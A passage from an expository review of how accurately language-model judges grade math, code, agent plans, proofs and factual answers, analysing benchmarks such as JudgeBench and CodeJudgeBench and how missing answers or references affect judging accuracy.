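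All four models judged math better than they solved it. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that logical errors in math are easy to identify, but a judge can also guess between two answers, which a solver cannot do. If GPT-4o solved each problem as often while judging as it did alone, chose the matching answer, and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 59% plus a quarter of the remaining 41%, or about 69%. It actually scored 75%. The same calculation gives 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which actually scored 66%. With only 56 problems, differences of this size could be chance, so there is only weak evidence that these judges were especially good at finding errors in math.

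On code, the calculation gives 80% for GPT-4o and 91% for Claude, but they scored 60% and 64%. All four models scored well below their calculated figures, so solving a programming problem evidently helped the models judge answers much less than solving a math problem did.

The likely reason is that a program has no short final answer to match. A judge that has worked out "280 dollars" can look for that number in both answers, but one that has written a correct program can't do the same, because another correct program may look completely different and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single character. The judge would have to work out whether two programs behave identically on every input, which language models do poorly. Oza, Govil and colleagues found in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* that even simple rewrites of a program significantly reduced models' ability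 to tell whether two programs were equivalent.

Alternatively, the judge can trace each program by hand on a difficult input, which takes a lot of writing. The standard judges on JudgeBench had 4,096 tokens, plus another 4,096 if they hadn't reached a verdict. They had to fit their own solution and an analysis of both programs within that limit. The reasoning models' results support this explanation. On the code pairs, GPT-4o scored 60% and Claude 64%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 93% and o3-mini (high) judged all 42 correctly.

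### The same pairs in 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, the oldest dating from April 2024. Besides JudgeBench and MT-Bench, the judges graded RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. On JudgeBench, every judge gave one verdict per pair, and 17 of them also graded each pair three to five times with the answers in both orders. A separate audit measured biases. The study collected about 541,000 verdicts in total.

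Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% on JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, and the small model Qwen 3 8B scored lowest, at 64.5%.

These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, because they come from a single order. GPT-4o's apparent rise from 56.6% to 66.7% is probably due to the scoring rule. Single-order scoring counts pairs on which the verdict flips as half right on average, and the both-orders rule counts them as wrong. If the judge calls no ties, the conversion is:

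both-orders score ≈ single-order accuracy − flip rate / 2

The flip rates come from the repeated runs, so the last column below is only an estimate.

| Judge | Single-order accuracy | Flip rate | Estimated both-orders score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.5% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.4% | 11.5% | 80% |
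| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 18.1% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 25.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 49% |

GPT-4o-mini provides a check on the method. Its estimated score is 49%, and Tan and colleagues measured 50.0% under the both-orders rule. Even on the stricter measure, the best judges therefore improved from 81% for o3-mini (high) in early 2025 to about 95% a year later.

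Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge by accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best by kappa, with 0.875 compared with Gemini's 0.841. With two equally common labels, kappa should be twice the accuracy minus one, which would be 0.93 for Gemini and 0.91 for Opus. All 21 published kappas are at or below the value this formula gives. Uneven labels can't be the cause of the shortfalls, because they would lower every judge's kappa, and Claude Sonnet 4's is almost exactly as expected (0.633 instead of 0.634).

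This is probably because the kappas count a judge's ties as disagreements, while the accuracy figures leave them out. If so, Gemini called a tie on about 5% of the pairs and Opus on about 2%. With ties counted as wrong, Opus would lead by about 94% to 92%.

The ranking also depends on which models were allowed to reason. To treat the judges alike, Norman and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of it. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, scored lower than GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from OpenAI that could still reason. GPT-5.4 would probably have done better with reasoning on.

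A score of 95% on JudgeBench is weak evidence of how well a judge does on problems it cannot solve. Tan and colleagues chose the questions because GPT-4o answered them inconsistently in 2024, and the strongest judges of 2026 can probably answer most of them.

### Code from stronger candidates

Stronger candidates can make the test hard again. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,352 pairs of answers from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The candidates wrote a program, repaired a faulty one, or predicted the correct output for a given input. The 26 judges, all from 2024 and 2025, had to choose the correct answer without running any code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two, so guessing gives 50%.

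Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy over the three tasks, at 82.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 79.9%. Judges that didn't reason at length stayed below 60%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, reached 65.6%.

Predicting outputs was the hardest task to judge. Qwen3-8B judged 71% of the pairs correctly when candidates wrote programs, but only 54% when they predicted outputs. An output is short enough to match against the correct answer, but the judge can do this only if it can work through the whole computation itself.

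On the pairs labelled hard, many judges scored below 50%, and one scored 37% on program writing. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the best judges got a pair right, so the hard pairs are ones that such judges had already failed. The low scores therefore do not show that something in these pairs misled the judges.

Accuracy depended as much on which model wrote the code as on which model judged it. When judges saw only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote and 73% of the pairs it wrote itself. The average for 12 judges was 79% on Claude's pairs and 62% on Gemini's. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, although Gemini's pairs may also come from harder problems.

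The difference grows when a judge has to choose among several samples. In a test with five programs per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred a correct program to every incorrect one in 82% of cases when Claude had written the programs, and in 42% when it had written them itself.

Scoring programs separately was less accurate than comparing them. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored each program from 1 to 5, it gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the wrong one in 7%, and both the same score in 47%. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% when it saw the two programs side by side.

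#### Order, names and comments

Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second program in all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Removing the comments from the code lowered accuracy by about one point on average, so the judges relied slightly on the candidate's explanations.

In the 2026 version of their study, Jiang, Chen and colleagues also changed variable names and added misleading comments, and all the judges were sensitive to these changes. Neither change affects what a program does, so a judge that traced the code accurately would give the same verdict. The judges must therefore have relied partly on what the code appeared to do.

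*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2026) studied six kinds of superficial change to code in five programming languages. Every judge tested gave some programs unfairly high or low scores, and the judges remained vulnerable when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring. A test case is of limited use to a judge that cannot run it, because the judge still has to work out for itself what the program would do.

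### Sequences of tool calls

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and its plans also have no short final answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on plans from five candidates. Each judge gave each plan four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and how much of the request they covered. A program calculated the same four scores by comparing the plan with a verified one. The study's main measure, alignment, is 100% minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's.

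Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests with no reference, all six judges converged on 77% to 82% alignment, regardless of size. They interpret this as a ceiling that comes mainly from the task's difficulty and that a more capable judge cannot overcome.

The measure makes this conclusion doubtful. A judge that gives everything full marks has an alignment equal to the candidate's average score, and the prompt did tell judges to give full marks by default. If the judges mostly did so, their alignment scores should be close to each other for any one candidate but differ between candidates. The published figures fit this pattern, with the six judges between 69% and 73% for the weakest candidate, SmolLM3-3B, and between 83% and 85% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both ranges are outside the supposed ceiling.

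Changing the default to half marks raised the average alignment by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B, but by no more than one point for the three strongest candidates. Verma and colleagues take the small gains for the strongest candidates as evidence that the task itself sets the limit. That may be partly right, but the way they made requests harder could also limit alignment. They reworded each request to be more ambiguous and kept the original plan as the only correct one, so a judge could lose points for accepting a different plan that also fitted the request. A human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of the scores for 120 hard requests, which suggests that such cases explain only part of the gap.

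More reasoning considerably improved verdicts on JudgeBench, but in this test, switching QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. This is probably because the judges in this test were not working out the correct plan, so the 77% to 82% range may not apply to a judge that does.

### Written proofs

The clearest 2026 evidence on grading proofs without a reference comes from Naik and colleagues, who also had the judges grade the same proofs repeatedly. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to about 25% less consistent across repeated grades. A single verdict from a small judge therefore depends more on chance than its average accuracy suggests.

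The gap in accuracy disappeared when judges had a correct proof to compare with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges 200 olympiad proofs, each with a reference proof, and measured how often they agreed with human experts on whether a proof should pass. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. These differences are within the margin of error, and a judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed on 71.5%. Grayzel suggests that judges have less to work out themselves when they have a reference. The comparison between the two studies is indirect because they used different proofs and mostly different judges, but it is consistent with the results on problems with final answers.

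*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares how well models write proofs, had less success with cheap judges. It tried GPT-OSS-120B and two other cheap models as judges of correctness, but used none of them because they were either too inaccurate or too biased in favour of particular candidates. Overall agreement with human graders can hide such a bias, which matters a great deal when ranking the candidates.

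The strongest judges of early 2026 also needed supervision. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade each solution to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad against a detailed marking scheme. When the three grades were within one point of each other, the study took the lowest, because language-model judges had proved too generous. Every solution was then reviewed by hand. Small problems with the wording of the marking schemes had often misled the judges.

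Giving partial credit is harder than marking a solution pass or fail. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 20 models grade solutions to the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, with and without a reference and marking scheme. They made 48 faulty solutions by planting errors in correct ones, and experts graded each from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76, and no model agreed with the experts that well. But 48 solutions are too few to measure precisely how far behind the best models were.

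Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by having the judge write an argument for each of the eight possible grades, rather than asking it for a grade outright. The judge then repeatedly rated how fair the arguments were, with more ratings going to the most promising grades. The resulting weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of the best earlier grading method they tested.

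## What happens on questions the judge gets wrong

Models that solve more problems are usually better judges on average, but that doesn't show how well a judge grades the particular questions it gets wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had each judge answer every question itself, then measured separately how well it graded answers to the questions it had solved and to those it had missed.

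### Finance questions graded by experts

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with full reference answers. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays 3,000 dollars in April 2023 and 9,000 dollars in each of the next two years. Accounting rules let it spread the 21,000-dollar total evenly, at 10,500 dollars a year, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is 7,875 dollars. A judge that doesn't know the rule might accept an answer of 3,000 dollars, the amount paid that year.

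Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the original references, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. For example, GPT-4 made a sign error and gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected the references by hand.

Six models from 2024 each answered the same 200 questions, for 1,200 answers in total. Three annotators graded each answer against the reference and marked it incorrect if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure. The remaining 1,036 answers formed the single-grading test. For the pairwise test, the researchers built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

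Five of the six models also served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not reliably produce a verdict in the required format. A question counted as solved if the experts had marked the judge's own answer correct. GPT-4o solved 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench questions, while Yi solved 36% and 65%.

### Agreement on solved and missed questions

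The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the experts in pairwise grading, measured by Cohen's kappa. In each cell, the first figure is for questions the judge had answered correctly and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
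| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

If GPT-4o called no ties, its kappas without a reference mean that it chose the correct answer in about 89% of pairs on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had missed. On the same assumption, Phi-4's kappa of −0.08 corresponds to 46%, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

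Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie. If ties are treated as a third label, a judge that guesses gets a kappa of 0 on average, however it guesses, which avoids the scoring problem on JudgeBench.

Giving a judge its own answer as the reference helped on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, this lowered kappa or left it unchanged, though most of the drops were within the margins of error. Such small drops suggest that the judges were already relying on much the same wrong solutions.

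In the simple model of solving and comparing, kappa without ties equals p − q, the judge's chance of reaching the correct answer minus its chance of reaching the candidate's wrong one. If a judge could never solve the questions it had missed, p would be 0 and kappa could not be positive. Phi-4's result fits this, but GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 does not. GPT-4o may have noticed some errors without knowing the answer. It may also have solved some of the missed questions while judging, since a question counted as missed after a single failed attempt.

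In single grading without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on those it had missed. Phi-4's was 0.48 and 0.03. A second set of prompts gave similar results for GPT-4o (0.47 and 0.10). With a human reference, GPT-4o did better on the questions it had missed (0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59), probably because the two groups contain different mixes of answers. Most answers to a question that GPT-4o missed are likely to be wrong, so a judge that errs mainly by rejecting correct answers has fewer chances to err. The pairwise test avoids this problem because its pairs are balanced.

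### Is the missing answer the cause?

The questions a judge gets wrong are also harder in general. They may have longer answers, more confusing wording or less reliable expert labels, any of which could lower agreement even for a judge that had the correct answer.

The human references help to test this explanation, because adding one leaves the question, the two answers and the expert labels unchanged. With a reference, GPT-4o's gap in kappa between solved and missed questions shrank from 0.48 to 0.09, Llama's from 0.40 to 0.01 and Phi-4's from 0.75 to 0.16. This suggests that long answers or unreliable labels were not the main problem for these three judges. Yi's kappa rose on both sets of questions, but its gap stayed at about 0.2.

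This is good evidence that the judges lacked the correct answer and would have graded well with it. It is weaker evidence that a judge's own failure to solve a question affects its grading, apart from how hard the question is in general, because a reference answer makes hard questions easier for every judge. A better test would compare two judges on the same questions, one that had solved them and one that had not.

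One of the paper's analyses comes close to measuring this, but it pools all five judges and covers only questions that GPT-4o had solved, which excludes the hardest ones. In single grading without a reference, kappa was 0.56 on questions the judge had also solved and 0.22 on questions it had not. All of GPT-4o's verdicts are in the first group, so part of the difference may come from comparing stronger judges with weaker ones.

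#### Experts and judges with the same reference

The experts graded against the same references that the judges received. They were told to treat the reference as correct even if they found an error in it, and to report the error separately. A judge with the human reference may therefore agree with the experts partly because both followed the same text.

One finance question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities worth $183.16 million, backed by property worth $550.75 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 33.3%, but the reference answer is 34.5% because it first subtracts from the property value a $20.35 million stake that the sponsor has to keep. A judge that didn't make this adjustment would have got the question wrong, and would probably disagree with the experts until it saw the reference. The judge lacked knowledge if the adjustment is standard practice,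 but if it isn't, the reference only supplied the convention the experts were using.

#### The judge's own answers

Each judge also had its own answers among those being judged. When one of them appeared in a pair, it was the correct answer if the judge had solved the question and the incorrect one if it had not. A preference for its own answers would therefore widen the gap in judging accuracy between solved and missed questions, even if the judge never worked out any answers while judging.

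This effect could be large. If four of the six answers to a question are wrong and the judge's own is among them, it appears in a quarter of the pairs that match a right answer with a wrong one. A judge that always chose its own answer, and was otherwise right 89% of the time, would be right on 67% of these pairs, close to GPT-4o's 65%. Such extreme favouritism is unlikely, but the paper doesn't report the split without the judges' own answers.

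### The same split with other candidates

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the same split in *Do Before You Judge*, but their candidates were three smaller models that did not serve as judges. The 11 judges, all from 2024 and 2025, included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's F1 score was 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on those it had missed. Gemini's scores were 91% and 35%. All 11 judges scored lower on the questions they had missed.

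However, F1 exaggerates the difference. It combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so it falls when few answers are correct. Consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its F1 is 91% when 80% of the answers are correct, but 39% when only 10% are, although its ability hasn't changed. The judges did tend to be lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

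Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between a judge solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it, holding constant whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They concluded that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can be small even when the effect is large. Suppose GPT-4o judges 89% of pairs correctly on solved questions and 65% on missed ones, as the kappas above suggest, and that 70% of pairs come from solved questions. The correlation is then about 0.28. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their results therefore suggest an effect of roughly the same size, although they used single grading.

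Using the judge's own answer as the reference raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this method gave better verdicts than ordinary prompting only for judges that could solve more than half of the questions. This fits GPT-4o's results in the finance study, where its own answer helped only on questions it had solved.

### Wrong and random references

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether references help because they are correct or because experts wrote them. The table shows single-grading kappas for all five judges together on the questions GPT-4o had solved.

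| Reference | All questions | Judge had solved | Judge had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by experts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o's checked references worked almost as well as the human ones, with a difference within the margins of error. Wrong references, which were human answers that people had edited to change the result but keep the style, lowered kappa to 0.21, so correctness mattered far more than who wrote the reference. Developers can therefore have experts check a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch, at least for questions the model can solve.

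On questions the judge had missed, kappa was 0.09 with a random reference and 0.22 with no reference, so extra text on its own did not help.

A judge that always followed a wrong reference would reject nearly every answer, so its kappa would be close to 0. The judges did better than that, mostly because they often mistakenly claimed that an answer agreed with the reference. Only GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. Wrong references are a practical risk, since more than a third of the MT-Bench references in this study were faulty.

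### Evidence from 2026 judges

No 2026 study seems to have repeated this split with newer judges across a broad set of questions. Gozel's coding test of Claude Opus 4.8 separated problems by whether the judge's own program was correct, but it was small and mainly examined the effect of having the judge solve the problem first. Two other studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares whole tasks instead of individual questions. It measures how often a judge scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of five-option research math questions, little more than the 20% expected from guessing, and its scores there were no better than chance, at 49%. It solved 57% of a set of factual questions and ranked answers to the same question correctly 74% of the time.

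DeepSeek V4-Flash, a 2026 model, showed a similar pattern. It solved 73% of the GPQA science questions and ranked 76% of the answer pairs correctly. On the research math, it solved 8% of the questions and usually ran out of tokens before answering. It ranked 31% of those answer pairs correctly.

But how well a judge ranks answers depends on more than how often it can solve the questions. The smaller DeepSeek-8B solved 35% of the factual questions and 37% of the GPQA questions, yet it ranked 75% of answer pairs correctly on the factual questions and only 48% on GPQA. One likely reason is that GPQA questions have only four options, while the factual questions are open-ended, so a judge's wrong answer matches the candidate's more often on GPQA.

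*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5. Six systems answered 755 questions about a type of solar cell, and a program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Many of these correct answers were statistics drawn from a large number of papers, so a judge could not work them out from the question alone.

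Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 when it saw the computed answer and 0.56 when it didn't. Giving it the passages each system had retrieved raised kappa only to 0.58, because it cannot work out a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. On questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time, kappa was at most 0.09 without the answer and at least 0.90 with it.

Han and colleagues did not test whether Opus 5.5 could answer the questions itself, so this isn't the same split. The near-perfect score is unsurprising, since the judge was given the answers and tolerance rules used to set the labels. Still, the results show that even a frontier judge from late 2026 can do little better than chance when it has no way to obtain the answer.

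### Why a validation score does not carry over

Developers usually test a judge on a set of labelled answers before using it elsewhere. The score depends on how many of the questions the judge can solve:

accuracy = share solvable × accuracy on solvable questions + share unsolvable × accuracy on unsolvable questions

Suppose a judge is 95% accurate on questions it can solve and 55% accurate on the rest. On a set where it can solve nine questions in ten, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 91%. On a set where it can solve three in ten, its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 67%. A developer who measured 91% on the first set and assumed the same for the second would overestimate the judge's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

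The best choice of judge can also depend on the question set. Llama 3.3 70B solved 85% of the MT-Bench questions but only 46% of the finance questions, while GPT-4o solved 75% and 68%. If the pairwise kappas above applied equally to both sets and there were no ties, Llama would be more accurate as a judge on MT-Bench (about 87% to GPT-4o's 83%), and GPT-4o would be more accurate on the finance questions (about 81% to Llama's 79%).

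Validation sets often contain too many solvable questions, because reliable labels are easier to get when the answer is easy to establish. Even in the finance study, the researchers dropped the 14% of answers for which experts could not settle on a verdict. The judges would probably have found many of these difficult too.

A judge's published benchmark score is also a poor guide to the share of questions it can solve. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet answered 84% of GPQA questions correctly when they counted only finished attempts, but 63% when they counted unfinished attempts as wrong. The figure was 55% on a newer set of similar questions that were less likely to have been in its training data. In the example above, replacing 84% with 55% would lower the judge's expected accuracy from 89% to 77%.

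*SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small judges on eight benchmarks. The best of them were 92% to 97% accurate on math but only 76% to 80% accurate on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This comparison doesn't establish how much of the drop came from questions that the judges could not solve.

#### Easy and hard questions in one score

Pooling the questions a judge solved with those it missed can also make the judge look better than it is on either group. In the finance study, Yi's kappa when grading single answers without a reference was 0.38 overall, but 0.23 on the questions it had solved and 0.18 on those it had missed.

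A judge can have a higher kappa overall than on easy or hard questions separately, because it gets credit for telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, and 80% of the answers to easy questions are correct, compared with 20% of the answers to hard ones. A judge that accepts 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, at random within each group, has a kappa of 0 in both groups. Overall it agrees with the labels 68% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.36.

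Comparing only answers to the same question removes this advantage. When Chen and colleagues made this comparison for Claude Sonnet on factual questions, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 86% to 74%. The lower figure is the relevant one when a judge has to choose among several answers to one question, as Landesberg's results with GPT-5 also suggest.

Accounting for difficulty also improves forecasts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a judge of software fixes was more lenient on easy problems. Estimating its error rates for each problem, instead of one pair for all problems, roughly halved the average forecast error, from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

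The share of wrong answers a judge accepts can also depend on which system wrote them, even when the questions stay the same. When Claude Opus 5.5 was not given the computed answers, it accepted 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from the solar-cell systems that retrieved text, but 47% of those from a system that could also query the database of device records. As a result, it put that system's accuracy at 66%, when the true figure was 53%.

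## Hard factual questions and long answers

Longer reasoning helped o3-mini much less on JudgeBench's knowledge questions than on logic or code, probably because thinking cannot replace missing knowledge. For example, a judge that never learned where a minor painter was born may, with more thinking, rule out a town founded after the painter's death, but it can't work out which of two plausible towns is correct.

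Sometimes a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. In an experiment in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), giving models the first token of the correct answer raised their accuracy by an estimated 23 points (95% interval 12 to 30), averaged over several languages. Easier guessing may explain part of the gain, since one token can rule out most wrong answers. But a complete correct answer is a stronger cue than one token, so a judge that sees one may recognise a fact it could not produce itself, although no cue helps with a fact it never learned.

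A false fact is also harder to spot than a false step in a derivation. Wrong derivations often contradict themselves, but a sentence that gives the wrong birthplace reads as fluently as one that gives the right birthplace.

How much a judge's lack of knowledge matters depends on the kind of answer and on whether the judge works from memory or has a document to check against. A short answer usually contains one fact to check, a long one may contain dozens, and experts may mark an answer down mainly for what it leaves out. When the document contains everything the judge needs, wrong verdicts usually come from errors in reading or comparing rather than from missing knowledge.

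### Short answers judged from memory

A judge that doesn't know the correct answer often accepts the one it is grading. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that is the most extreme result and not a typical error rate. The new verdicts generally agreed with human grades on a subset of the answers, so the references were mostly correcting the judges.

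References sometimes make much less difference. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a six-language study whose best judge had a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with references and 0.63 to 0.68 without them. The researchers had trained that judge for the task.

The November 2026 solar-cell test by Han and colleagues gives error rates for each judge. All six systems used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write answers of two to five sentences, and only 20.4% of the answers were correct. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the second is the share of correct answers that it rejected.

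| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved material | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 31% | 9 / 33% | 0.1 / 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46 / 41% | 30 / 41% | 10 / 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 / 22% | 26 / 45% | 17 / 7% |

Not all judges over-credit answers. Without being given the correct answer, Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the right answers and accepted relatively few wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, accepted more than half of the wrong ones and put the systems' overall accuracy at 62%, three times the true figure.

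A simple model separates what a judge can tell from how it guesses. Suppose it recognises whether an answer is right in a share k of cases, and accepts a share a of the rest:

share of correct answers accepted = k + (1 − k) × a

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − k) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives k. Opus 5.5 accepted 69% of the correct answers and 11% of the wrong ones, so k is 58%, and it accepted about 27% of the answers it couldn't assess. For Qwen3-8B, k is only 20%, and it accepted about 72% of the answers it couldn't assess. Under these equations, balanced accuracy is 1/2 + k/2, which doesn't depend on a. A stricter prompt that only lowers a would therefore reduce over-crediting without making the judge better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

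The value of k depends on more than knowledge of solar cells, because a judge can also reject an answer that contradicts itself or fails to address the question. This may be how Opus 5.5 did so well without the correct answers, many of which were statistics it could not have remembered.

In the last column of the table, the judges had the correct answer and the permitted margin of error in front of them, so missing knowledge cannot explain their mistakes. Opus 5.5 made almost none. The two Qwen judges still made a fair number, so they had trouble both knowing the correct answer and comparing other answers with it.

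When they weren't given the correct answers, both Qwen judges ranked the system that answered from memory first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%. Since Qwen3-14B had also written the answers, it may have repeated the same factual errors when judging them. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same model family and may have shared some of those errors, but its general leniency probably mattered more.

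Even questions about a single paper were difficult for Opus 5.5. It accepted 35% of the wrong answers to these questions when it had only the question and answer, and 30% when it also had the retrieved passages. Papers on solar cells report results for many devices, and a passage may give an efficiency of 16.5% without identifying the device as the best cell or a control. More careful reading would not have helped in such cases, because that detail wasn't in the passage.

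Judges also give generous scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes the clustering to the fact that most answers seem strong when a judge sees them alone.

Some apparent over-crediting is due to incorrect labels. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their sample from one factual dataset were correct.

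### Claims checked against a document

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. In fact, one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed the reply alone to a judge three times, and the judge found no error each time. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the mistake and cited the price range.

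A more capable judge could not have solved this problem from the reply alone. If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply has identical input in both cases, so it can be right in both only if its verdict changes at random. Knowing what building work costs doesn't help either, because the reply is about what the passages contain.

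Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored within about two points of each other in both conditions.

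The labels record whether a document supports a claim, so a judge that correctly remembers the claim as true still loses credit if the document doesn't mention it. The judges' low scores without the document therefore don't show that they lacked knowledge. The errors they still made with the document are better evidence that they had trouble reading it, although some may come from wrong labels.

Finding the right passage was not the judge's main difficulty in this study. Hiding the correct document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. When shown only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text.

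### Answers with many claims

Small error rates add up when an answer contains many claims. Consider a 40-claim answer with one false claim, and a judge that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones:

expected catches = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

expected false alarms = 39 × 0.05 = 1.95

So only about 29% of the flags point to a real error. If all 40 claims are true, the probability that the judge flags none of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

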